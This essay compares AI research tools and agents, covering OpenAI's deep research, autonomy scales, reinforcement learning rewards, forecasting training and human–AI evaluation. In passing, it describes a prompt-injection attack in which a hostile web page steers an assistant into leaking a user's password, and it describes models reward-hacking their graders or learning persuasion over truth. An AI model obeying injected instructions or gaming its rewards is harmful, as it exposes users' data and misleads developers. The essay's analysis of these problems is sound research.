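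The assistant then searches, reads what it finds, and decides what to search for next. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), includes records of real searches. In one, the model had to find a 2012 conference paper in the journal *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmons, and name the compound it studied. The model searched for nanoparticle papers from that year and tried the journal's filters. When a page wouldn't load, it looked for cached copies. It then worked out that the papers came from a spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society, and searched for the meeting instead.

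In another example, a researcher asked how glassy polymers absorb gas mixtures and wanted only open sources. The model looked for an open-access article, inferred that two of its equations were probably images, and considered trying the PDF or an older paper. It also briefly considered whether the topic was related to equations for superconducting cables, though the two are unrelated.

Finally, the assistant writes the report and attaches a source to each main claim. The official gets a list of the sources and a record of the steps the assistant took.

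She has handed many small decisions to the assistant. It chose the search terms and which results to open. It also decided whether a manufacturer's press release was good enough, which of two conflicting studies to believe, and when to stop looking. If she had searched by hand, she would at least have seen the titles of the papers she skipped. The history helps a little, but at launch a model wrote that too. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which documents the system's training and safety tests, explains that a second, smaller model summarised the first one's reasoning for the user.

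### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI trained the original assistant end to end with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. The model attempted whole research tasks and learned from the results when to plan, search, backtrack and write, instead of following steps written by a programmer.

Some of the tasks had a known answer. Others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain. Another language model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric. A weakness of this method is that a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If a rubric on vaccines omitted how quickly protection fades, a response could leave it out without losing points.

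Forethought trusts scaffolds more than end-to-end training, but OpenAI used end-to-end training to build Deep Research, a very useful epistemic tool. The company doesn't seem to have found the choice difficult. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview with product leaders Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, offers the long-term advice that reinforcement learning will probably be critical to building the most powerful agents.

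### How far to trust the reports

OpenAI warned at launch that the assistant sometimes made up facts, had trouble telling authoritative sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. The last problem may also show up in one of the company's safety tests, which is meant to detect stereotyping and includes some questions that don't give enough information to answer. The assistant got 95% of the clear questions right, but only 63% of the ambiguous ones, where the right answer was "unknown".

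*DeepTRACE*, an outside audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2025), measured how accurately AI search engines and deep-research assistants cite their sources. The researchers split each answer into separate statements and used a language model to decide which of the listed sources supported each one. They had compared the model's judgments with those of human raters. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. The deep-research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but they still tended to argue only one side of contested questions.

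Omissions are harder to measure, because someone has to know what the answer should have included. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a team led by the data company Scale AI had experts write more than 2,500 criteria for good answers to realistic research requests. The best assistants, including Google's and OpenAI's, met fewer than 68% of these criteria on average. They lost points mostly for missing context that the request left unstated and for reasoning poorly about what they found.

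The companies have since moved to newer models, so these figures are a better guide to the kinds of errors than to how common those errors are today.

If citation accuracy rises, the remaining errors will be harder to catch. Suppose the vaccine report makes 60 cited claims and the official checks ten at random. At 70% accuracy, 18 claims have bad citations, and she has a 98% chance of finding at least one. At 95% accuracy, only three do, and her chance falls to 43%. She might then trust the whole report, including a bad citation for the claim she relies on to decide how many doses to buy. Checking citations also won't reveal a study that the assistant never opened.

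### From reading to acting

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it already planned to combine it with Operator, a separate product that could click and type on websites. It combined the two in July. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator couldn't analyse anything in depth or write a detailed report, while deep research couldn't use a website's controls to narrow down results or read pages behind a login. Users had also been asking Operator many research questions.

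The combined system had two kinds of browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Gmail. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding obscure information online, 17.4 percentage points higher than deep research. OpenAI trained it to ask permission before making a purchase, required the user to watch while it sent email, and had it refuse bank transfers.

These systems have since become more independent. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that an earlier agent mode in OpenAI's web browser tended to stop after a few minutes, whereas OpenAI claimed that its successor, ChatGPT Work, could work on a project for hours. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe later changes. From late August 2026, Work could complete tasks on some websites that need a login, such as booking an appointment or filling in a passport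 renewal, with the user confirming any reservation or payment. In September OpenAI announced that people could run deep research inside Work and turn the findings into a document, presentation or spreadsheet. Later that month it introduced always-on agents called "dots". A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it may do alone, and the dot keeps working between conversations.

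OpenAI's deep research is still a separate mode, but it has moved closer to being a tool. At launch, OpenAI encouraged people to step away for the 5 to 30 minutes that a report took. Since February 2026, users have been able to follow its progress and interrupt it. It can read from connected apps but not write to them.

### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's agents

The argument over whether AI can remain a tool is much older than these products. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but leaves the driver to decide whether to take them. After working out the best action, an agent carries it out, while a tool explains it to the user, along with its likely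 consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that even very advanced AI could work as a tool, and that people would be much safer if it did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that the explanation is the hard part. A driver choosing a route cares about few consequences, mainly time and distance, but a plan for an economy or a new drug has an enormous number of consequences. To pick out the important ones, a system must already understand well what people care about.

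The writer Gwern Branwen made a different case against the idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He first argues on economic grounds that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, because a system is slower and more expensive when a person must approve each action.

His second argument is more damaging to Karnofsky's position, because it applies even to someone who only wants advice. Deciding what to look up, how long to think, which software to run and which data to learn from are all actions. A system that has learned to choose these actions well will give better answers than one that has to use whatever it is given, so on this view the best tool for answering questions will be an agent internally.

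Deep research fits the second argument well. OpenAI found that the assistant completed more expert-level tasks when allowed more tool calls, and the move to ChatGPT agent made it better at both finding information and acting.

Neither result fully isolates the benefit of letting the model choose its next step. More tool calls also mean more computation, which helps by itself. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions, deep research scored 67.4% with one attempt per question and 72.6% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts. That gain of about five points came from repetition, with no extra freedom for the model. ChatGPT agent had a new model as well as new tools. A fairer test would give one model the same number of searches twice, once from a list fixed in advance and once of its own choosing. The fixed list would be unlikely to win on a task like the plasmon question, where each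 search depended on the one before.

The evidence on how much human time the assistant saves is weaker. Experts in OpenAI's internal tests judged that it had automated several hours of difficult work, and the company estimates that it saved four hours on the polymer question. These are the seller's estimates, and it isn't clear that they subtract the time needed to check the report.

In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to people's health data, so that ChatGPT can normally use the data without asking each time. The company's reason was that more than 70% of the people using the feature had already chosen this setting, which may be better evidence of what users want. These users gave up control over what ChatGPT reads, which is less serious than letting it spend money, and it still has to ask before emailing the data to someone. But they did so because being asked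 was a nuisance, which is the pressure Gwern described.

Deep research doesn't support the idea that agents must displace tools. OpenAI sells agents that act, but it has also kept an assistant that only reads, and has given users more control over that assistant since launch. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system can stop at giving advice. But he pictured one calculation followed by an explanation, whereas a deep-research report follows a long chain of actions that the explanation only partly covers.

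### Levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish it from agency, which depends on what the system can do. A program that runs calculations all day unsupervised has high autonomy but little agency, while a system with dozens of tools has high agency but little autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask for advice.

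They illustrate this with a single request, to help someone understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. The model and its tools stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

1. **Operator.** The user runs the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent divide the work. The user can rewrite the plan or take over a task.
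3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for direction. The user can comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent makes contact only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential step signed off.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off.

The scale is useful because it shows that a more capable model doesn't have to be more autonomous, but an agent's level is hard to measure. Feng and colleagues suggest letting an agent try a set of tasks alone, then adding help until it passes. An agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But this test measures capability, through how much help the agent needs, while their definition is based on how much user involvement the agent's design calls for. The test would therefore misgrade a highly capable assistant that always consults its user.

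Researchers also disagree about familiar products. Zou and colleagues give GitHub Copilot, which helps people write code, as an example of an autonomous agent, but Feng and colleagues think the copilot metaphor belongs at level 1.

### Four tests on three products

People who try to separate tools from agents tend to rely on one of four questions. The table below shows how these questions apply to three OpenAI products as of autumn 2026. The levels in the last row are approximate.

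| | Deep research | ChatGPT Work on a website | A dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The user, for each report | The user, for each task | The user, once, for ongoing work |
| Who chooses the steps? | The system, within a plan the user can edit | The system | The system, including what to do between conversations |
| Does it change anything outside itself? | No, it only reads | Yes, after confirmation if the step is consequential | Yes, within limits the user sets |
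| Can a person check the result? | Partly, and it takes time | Easily for a booking | Depends on the work, and there may be a lot of it |
| Autonomy level | 2–3 | 4 | 4, sometimes close to 5 |

A person sets the goal for all three products, so the first question barely distinguishes them. The question gets harder to answer as goals become broader. Someone who tells a dot to keep a project on schedule has set a goal, but the dot works out what that involves each week.

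All three are agents by the second question, which is the test that matters for Gwern's argument. The test is very strict because it rules out almost any system that can look something up and then decide to look up something else. A supporter of tools who adopted it would have to give up deep research or make the official approve every search.

The third question separates deep research from the other two products, which is probably where most people would draw the line. It is a good test for accidents, since an error in a report can't make a booking by itself. But reading web pages carries some risk, because each request sends information to whoever runs the site. A malicious page could try to get an assistant to put a user's password into a web address. OpenAI therefore stopped deep research from constructing its own web addresses, and also trained the model to resist instructions hidden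 in web pages. In tests after this training, two of 1,166 such attacks worked, but OpenAI expects real attackers to be more sophisticated.

The fourth question can reverse the order, so that the product that changes nothing in the world needs the most supervision. A person can see in seconds whether Work booked the right appointment. Properly checking a report on vaccines could take days, and some faults, such as a missing study, leave nothing in the report to check.

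Classifying systems by level of autonomy also gives a different result from the third question. Feng and colleagues put Operator, which could click and type on websites, at level 2 because the user could step in at any time. Deep research as first released, when users were invited to come back in half an hour, was closer to level 4.

The right test depends on the danger. A ministry worried about unauthorised purchases should ask whether the system can change anything outside itself, which a deep-research assistant can't. If it is more worried about being misled, it should ask whether its staff can check the result. By that test, a read-only assistant may be a bigger risk than an agent that books appointments.

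## Why reinforcement learning favours agents over judgment support

Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train its research assistant, needs a score for everything the model tries. The cheapest and most reliable scores come from programs. A program can check within seconds whether code works, but it can't measure whether a briefing helped a health official decide well. AI companies therefore find it much easier to train an agent that writes software than a tool that improves someone's judgment, even if they want both equally.

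### How verifiable rewards work

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program can compute. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such rewards to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They gave it maths problems with known answers and programming problems with test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored every attempt. An algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compared each attempt with the others:

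A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and A_i is the attempt's "advantage". The algorithm makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far the model can change in one step.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem. Two pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and six fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write code like the two successes. If all eight had passed or failed, every reward would equal the average and the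 model would learn nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the model how to solve a problem. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers in which it checked its work and tried other approaches, although the scoring program rewarded only correct answers and the right format.

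### Why advice is hard to score

DeepSeek trained this model for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, so its programs scored about 5.3 million attempts. Scoring on that scale has to be quick and cheap. The scores also have to be repeatable and hard to game, because the model will learn to exploit any flaw that earns it a higher reward.

Code does well on all of these. Tests for a short program run in seconds and give the same verdict every time. A model can cheat by writing code that works only on the test cases, but developers can add tests that it hasn't seen. Guo and colleagues write that they made little use of reinforcement learning on larger software projects because checking took too long, and that their model improved little on such projects. Agents have since become much better at long software tasks, so developers seem to have found ways around the delay.

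Now suppose the model writes eight briefings to help the health ministry decide how many vaccine doses to buy. Nobody will know how the purchase turned out until winter ends. Even then, a mild winter could make a wise purchase look wasteful. Officials who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much to pay to prevent one hospital admission, so they could score the same briefing differently.

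The score also depends on who reads the briefing. An official who has read one briefing can't forget it before reading the next, so a fair comparison needs eight officials. They will differ in how much they know and how cautious they are, so the best briefing might score lowest because it went to the least informed reader. Programming tests don't have this problem because the computer starts afresh each time.

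Suppose an automatic check costs $0.001, while a person paid $30 an hour needs ten minutes to judge a briefing. These illustrative prices exclude the cost of writing the tests or generating the answers.

| | Cost of one score | Cost of a million scores |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | $0.001 | $1,000 |
| Ten-minute human judgment | $5 | $5 million |

A large AI company could afford $5 million, but a university group or a charity probably couldn't. Delay is a problem for all of them. DeepSeek's model produced about 650 batches of attempts during training, learning from each before producing the next. If the scores for each batch had taken a day to arrive, training would have taken nearly two years. If each batch had had to wait six months for a winter to end, training would have taken 325 years.

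### Training on resolved questions

Forecasting suits reinforcement learning better than most kinds of judgment do, because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. A developer can ask a model about something that happened after its training data ended and score the forecast immediately.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave a small model news headlines from before the forecast date, asked for a probability, and used the negative of the Brier score as the reward. They trained it on 10,000 market questions and 100,000 program-generated questions, then tested it on 1,265 later questions. With seven forecasts combined per question, the model scored 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.202 for o1, a much larger OpenAI model. It was still well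 behind human traders, whose market price scored 0.151. Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, which owns the method that generated the extra questions.

The standard advantage formula worked badly for forecasting. It led the model to put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0% or 100%. When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the share of forecasts in those ranges fell to 7.9%.

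Dividing by the standard deviation can train a model to be overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 90% and 99%. If the event happens, the 99% forecast has a slightly better Brier score, 0.0001 instead of 0.01 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, the 99% forecast scores much worse, 0.98 instead of 0.81. The rare large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so the 90% forecast rightly gets the higher reward on average. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The 99% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 once, so training favours it.

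Removing the division caused a different problem. The model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, so the researchers had to penalize this. Developers can solve such problems, but a method that works for code may need substantial changes before it works for judgment.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, wanted more forecasting questions than prediction markets could supply, and fewer yes-or-no questions, because a model can get about half of those right with bad reasoning and still be rewarded. Their system turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, usually a name or a place. After training on these questions, a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, forecast events from May to August 2025 about as well as much larger commercial models.

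When the researchers left hints about the answers in the questions, training made the model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints. The choice of reward mattered too. Rewarding only correct answers harmed calibration, while rewarding only the Brier score made the model explore less on hard questions. Combining the two rewards gave the best results.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast events that hadn't happened yet, so the answers couldn't have leaked. Each evening, an agent received 500 questions about the next day, searched the web and gave a probability for each. The next evening, the system looked up the outcomes and updated the model. Three small models became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days. The system discarded about 36% of questions because their answers weren't available after a day.

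That system also discards every question that takes longer than a day to settle, including most questions a government cares about. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F the next day. Training on such questions may teach a model to search well and avoid overconfidence, but it gives no direct practice at predicting the effects of a policy.

Using past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but once a model's training data include an outcome, the model can recall the answer instead of forecasting it. Maths problems can remain useful for years. Turtel and colleagues found that even showing a model the same forecasting questions twice caused severe overfitting. Forethought has suggested training highly capable models only on old data so that developers can test them on longer-range forecasts. A model trained only on data up to 2016 could practise ten-year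 forecasts, but a company would have to build it specially.

### Rubrics and model graders

When no event will settle a question, developers can have another model grade the answer against a rubric, as OpenAI did in part of its research assistant's training. A rubric for the vaccine briefing might give two points for estimating a range of possible winter admissions, two for explaining how quickly protection fades, and one for giving the strongest argument against buying. The grader can score a briefing within seconds, before the winter's admissions are known.

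A model trained with another model as its grader can learn to get higher scores without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Guo and colleagues did not use model graders for maths and code for this reason. For general questions they had no good alternative, so they trained a grader on 66,000 pairs of answers, using another model's judgment of which answer in each pair was better. They used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because they found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking.

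Those steps seem to have had a large effect. In the final stage, the model's score on ArenaHard, a benchmark of answers to users' requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. But ArenaHard also uses an AI model as its judge, and DeepSeek had used the benchmark's prompt format to create the data for its own grader, so some of the gain may reflect AI judges' preferences.

A specific rubric should be harder to game than a general request for a helpful answer, but it usually rewards signs of good reasoning rather than correct conclusions. Han and colleagues raise this objection to Echo, a forecasting system that the company UniPat AI trained with rubrics. A forecaster can start from a base rate, consider both sides and still be consistently wrong.

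Rubrics have an advantage over outcomes when people disagree about values. No outcome can show how much the ministry should pay to prevent one hospital admission, but a rubric can require a briefing to show how the best choice changes with that amount. For a tool that informs people instead of deciding for them, showing this may be more useful than giving a single right answer.

### Simulated users

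Another way to avoid the cost of human judgments is to have a model play the user. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Microsoft published CollabLLM, a method that trains an assistant in simulated conversations. Scoring each reply on its own encourages an assistant to answer at once, even when it has misunderstood the request. CollabLLM instead continues the conversation with a simulated user and scores the reply by how well the conversation turns out. A question that clears up a misunderstanding can then score higher than a fast but useless answer. When real people used the trained assistant to write documents, they were more satisfied and finished sooner.

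This is encouraging, because asking good questions is a large part of giving advice. But people can be satisfied with an assistant and finish their work quickly without making better judgments.

Simulated users also differ from real ones. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that simulations probably underrepresent fatigue, emotions, cognitive biases and the diversity of real people. A simulated official might carefully read all 30 pages of a briefing, while a real one might read only the first page on the way to a meeting. Training on the simulation would produce longer briefings that don't help real officials. Kulveit and colleagues would use simulated users for early screening and keep testing with real people.

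### Rewarding improvement in the person

The most direct approach would be to reward a tool for making its user more accurate. Suppose an official puts the vaccine's chance of success at 60% before using the tool and 70% afterwards, and the trial succeeds. The official's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.09, and the tool earns a reward of 0.07.

A tool could earn this reward by making a good forecast and persuading the official to copy it. That would improve the decision but teach the official very little. To reward teaching, developers would have to test the official later without the tool, which would delay the score by days or weeks.

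The rewards would also be noisy. Suppose version A of a tool improves people's Brier scores by 0.02 more than version B does, and the improvement varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.2. A trial would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $5 per person, this one comparison would cost about $15,700. A company could easily pay that to choose between two finished products. Reinforcement learning can use comparisons that are inconclusive on their own, because it averages over many of them, but it would still need an enormous number of people.

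Developers might be tempted to use a faster measure, such as whether the official changed their mind. Forethought points out that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. Rewarding an AI for changing people's minds would train it to persuade them, whether or not its claims were true.

It may be better to use human experiments to find quick measures that work. Forethought proposes testing which kinds of argument help people reach the truth on questions that are hard to verify. If people consistently judged claims more accurately after seeing the strongest counterargument, developers could add a requirement to include it to a rubric and have a model check for it millions of times. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that developers need to know that a quick measure tracks what they think it does before they train on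 it. The experiments would need repeating, because a model might learn to produce counterarguments that satisfy the grader but don't help people.

### Benchmarks that leave people out

Developers also partly use benchmarks to choose what to work on, and most benchmarks test AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues observe that researchers usually call a problem solved when an AI beats a human baseline on its own. Forethought explains that a good measure speeds up progress because a system can train on it automatically and developers treat it as a target. Tasks that a program can score therefore tend to attract more training and more attention.

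An AI tested alone usually gets no credit for asking what the user needs or explaining an answer so that the user can spot a mistake. The AI that scores best can even be a worse assistant. Kulveit and colleagues cite research by Bansal and others showing that maximising an AI's accuracy on its own can make a team of people and AI less effective, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

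Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, explains that each evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. It summarises a model's performance as

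Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the team's score, K is the computing budget and L is the number of minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the score of people alone, and setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone. Researchers can also measure how much one more minute of human time adds.

Suppose the ministry tests two models on past purchasing decisions and gives its officials 30 minutes for each. The scores below are invented.

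| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | 74 | 80 |
| Officials with AI | 86 | 81 |
| Gain for officials from using the AI | 26 | 21 |
| Gain for the AI from involving officials | 12 | 1 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank model B first, but the ministry would make better decisions with model A. If the ministry had no officials to spare, model B would be the better choice.

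The main objection is cost. Kulveit and colleagues respond by proposing three levels of testing: cheap tests of AI alone to check basic abilities, simulated users to improve the design, and real people when a system is close to release. The Stanford lab suggests recruiting online workers, comparing models inside products that people already use, and running competitions for teams of people and AI. It says its own evaluations are still in preparation.

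Two early benchmarks show why such tests are useful and hard to design. In *CentaurBench*, Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had AI models either complete seven work tasks themselves or write advice for a weaker model that would do the work. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. On three, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models tested. Only one adviser improved the results on average. The obvious weakness is that both the worker and the judges were AIs. People might ignore bad advice that a weak model follows, or misunderstand good advice that it can use.

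*CentaurEval* (2025) describes a programming benchmark whose tasks need both a person and an AI. Each task includes something that the best coding agents can't do and enough repetitive work that a person would be inefficient alone. This design makes collaboration measurable, but it also guarantees that people will be useful. As coding agents improve, the designers will have to keep finding tasks that agents can't do alone.

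If an AI becomes so good that its users only introduce errors, the best way to raise the team's score on any joint benchmark is to persuade them to leave its answers alone. A developer who wants to preserve people's own skills would have to measure those skills separately. A joint test with a few hundred people can compare finished models, but it can't supply the millions of rewards needed for training.

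### How far the argument holds

The progress of AI forecasters is the best evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning does little to improve judgment. They now roughly match top human forecasters on short-range questions. Most are built on general models rather than models trained only to forecast, so some of their judgment seems to come from general progress in AI. It is hard to say how much comes from training on maths and code, because newer models also have more data and better search.

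Guo and colleagues offer a somewhat cleaner test, because they measured their model before and after a stage of training on reasoning tasks. Its score rose from 59.0% to 74.0% on the maths competition and from 74.1% to 83.8% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions in many subjects, so the benefits extended beyond maths and code. But its ArenaHard score fell from 77.0 to 73.2, and they concluded that this training had little effect on the qualities users prefer. Since people often prefer answers that flatter them, this is only weak evidence that judgment failed to improve.

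Chandak and colleagues have more direct evidence that gains can carry over. After training on forecasting questions, their model was also better calibrated on several unrelated benchmarks, and its long-term predictions were more consistent with each other. Calibration, or matching confidence to accuracy, is useful for almost any kind of advice. But these benchmarks also had known answers, so it is less clear whether the improvement would extend to disputed policy questions.

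The argument also exaggerates how much reinforcement learning helps agents. Whether a program can score a task has little to do with how autonomous the system is. An agent that negotiates with vaccine manufacturers or manages a team is hard to train for the same reasons as a tool that writes briefings, because success comes late and depends on people. A system that only answers maths questions has no autonomy but is well suited to this kind of training. Reinforcement learning most clearly favours agents in programming, where they can work through many steps and a program can still check the result.

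Training doesn't determine how people use a model, either. Kulveit and colleagues report that, in recent editions of Anthropic's Economic Index, an automatic classifier counted 52% of tasks as augmenting people, up from 47% in 2025. This shows that people often choose to work with models that companies have trained mainly to work alone, though it doesn't show that those people judged better.

The evidence suggests that verifiable rewards work well for training systems to make their own judgments, at least where events settle the answer, but less well for training them to help people judge. A forecasting model gets the same reward for the right probability whether its explanation is clear or useless to the official. *CentaurBench* found a similar gap between doing a task well and giving good advice about it. Better models will probably make the ministry's forecasts more accurate without special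 effort, but helping officials understand those forecasts, question them and use them well will likely need its own tests and training.

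## What changes when tools and agents run on the same models

When a company improves a frontier model, it improves both the tools and the agents that run on it. For example, a forecasting tool that advises a health ministry and an agent that buys vaccines by itself may both run on the same model. People who want to favour tools but don't train frontier models can only work on what is built around the model.

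### The model and what builders add

An AI product has two layers. The first is a frontier model, which only a few companies train. The second is everything the product's builder adds: data, a scaffold, an interface, checks on the output and a name that users trust. In a hypothetical example, a forecasting tool and a purchasing agent run on the same model, and each is scored out of 100 on its own test.

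| | Tool | Agent | Tool's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, nothing added | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Current model, with the tool builder's additions | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Better model, nothing added | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Better model, additions keep their value | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| Better model, additions lose most of their value | 77 | 65 | 12 |
| Better model, agent builders copy half the additions | 85 | 70 | 15 |

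The better model improves the tool by 15 points, more than the builder's additions do, but doesn't change the tool's lead over the agent. The additions double that lead. The builder can lose the extra lead if the next model does the same work without the additions, or if agent builders copy them.

In practice, model upgrades don't improve tools and agents equally. A model trained heavily on programming may help the agent more, while one trained on forecasting questions may help the tool more. The laboratory, rather than the builder, chooses what to train the model on.

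### Additions that outlast a model

Scaffolds written for one model tend to become less useful as models change. Forethought gives the example of automated translation, where deep learning made earlier tools obsolete. It suggests curating good datasets instead of refining model-specific scaffolds. Forecasting bots are a partial exception, since elaborate scaffolds seemed to matter more in Metaculus's 2026 tournaments than in those of 2025. But the leading builders have probably had to keep revising their scaffolds.

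A forecaster's archive of past questions lasts longer, though it loses some uses when the model changes. The numbers that correct one model's calibration may not suit the next, so the builder has to estimate them again. Old questions are also poor tests of a new model that was trained on the answers. But forecasters can still use the archive to look up how often vaccines pass their final trials, whichever model they use.

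Checks that depend on people can keep working when the technology changes completely. Community Notes applied its existing rules to AI writers in 2025, because its algorithm scores notes by what volunteers think of them, regardless of who wrote them.

An established user base can also outlast many models. Cursor, an AI coding product, worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. Fortune (2026) reported in June that SpaceX would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. SpaceX had already merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, so it had its own models but needed a strong coding agent. Tunguz (2026) wrote that xAI's weekly volume had fallen 90% from its peak by April, while Cursor had millions of developers but relied on other companies' models.

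According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, SpaceX dropped the Cursor brand on 30 November and renamed the product Grok Build, with a new interface designed for agents. The product kept its user base after the name changed. The users and interface that make a tool valuable can therefore help its owner sell agents.

An addition keeps a tool ahead of agents only if it helps the tool's users and is of little use to agents. A database of vaccine trials wouldn't qualify, because it would help a purchasing agent as much as an official. Showing officials which assumption matters most, or testing whether they notice the tool's errors, would mainly help the officials.

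Forethought's distinction between understanding the world and building technology suggests another way to favour tools, which is to improve the skills that matter more for understanding. Understanding relies more on combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias, while technology is more modular and easier to model mathematically. A method that removes political bias from a briefing should therefore be more useful to a policy adviser than to a coding agent. Forethought accepts that there are exceptions, and an agent that negotiates with governments would be one.

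### How tool-building can help agents

The most obvious way a tool builder helps agents is by paying a laboratory that also develops them. If a firm pays $4 million a year to a laboratory with annualised revenue of $47 billion, it adds about 0.01% to that revenue. If the laboratory's revenue doubles every year, the firm's fees help it reach its next revenue milestone about an hour sooner. A hundred such firms would bring the milestone forward by only four or five days. The effect on research is smaller still, because the laboratory spends part of the fees on serving the firm.

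Usage data could matter more, depending on what users do. Suppose 100 officials each correct ten forecasts a day for 250 working days. Their 250,000 corrections a year would be a tiny amount of text for a large laboratory. But if each correction took ten minutes of expert judgment at $30 an hour, collecting them separately would cost $1.25 million. The corrections would also cover the kind of judgment that programs can't score. A builder can limit the laboratory's use of this data with a contract that forbids training on it. Cursor instead spent months training a model jointly with SpaceX, even before the sale.

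A scaffold can help agents directly if its builder publishes the code. A module that searches for evidence and detects contradictions would be useful to almost any agent. The effect is probably small if the module duplicates what laboratories already have, but a new technique could spread to all of them. Keeping the code private would prevent this but also keep the code from other tool builders.

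Published benchmarks could have a larger effect than fees because every laboratory can use them for years. Forethought likes benchmarks partly because they can inspire work on a capability for that long. If a forecasting benchmark brought general AI progress forward by one day across the industry, the effect would be over 20 times the hour in the fee example. A benchmark that tests whether people make better decisions with AI should help agents less than one that tests AI alone.

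Investor interest is the hardest channel to estimate and could be the largest. SpaceX's price for Cursor is 15,000 times the $4 million in annual fees, and SpaceX was paying for a product that would help it compete in coding agents. Cursor is an extreme case because agents work best at programming. A successful fact-checker would probably attract far less money to agents.

Most tools' fees therefore do little for agents. The other channels could outweigh a tool's benefits if they take away enough preparation time, but a builder can reduce their effects by choosing carefully what to publish and whom to sell to.

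### Suppliers that also compete

A company that builds on a rented model depends on a supplier that may sell a rival product. Cursor used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have their own coding agents. Tunguz noted that this also put pressure on Cursor's profit margins.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it planned to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones before then. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel the contract after a change of owner, and it gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

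OpenAI wrote that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company, and cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its own models, a practice called distillation.

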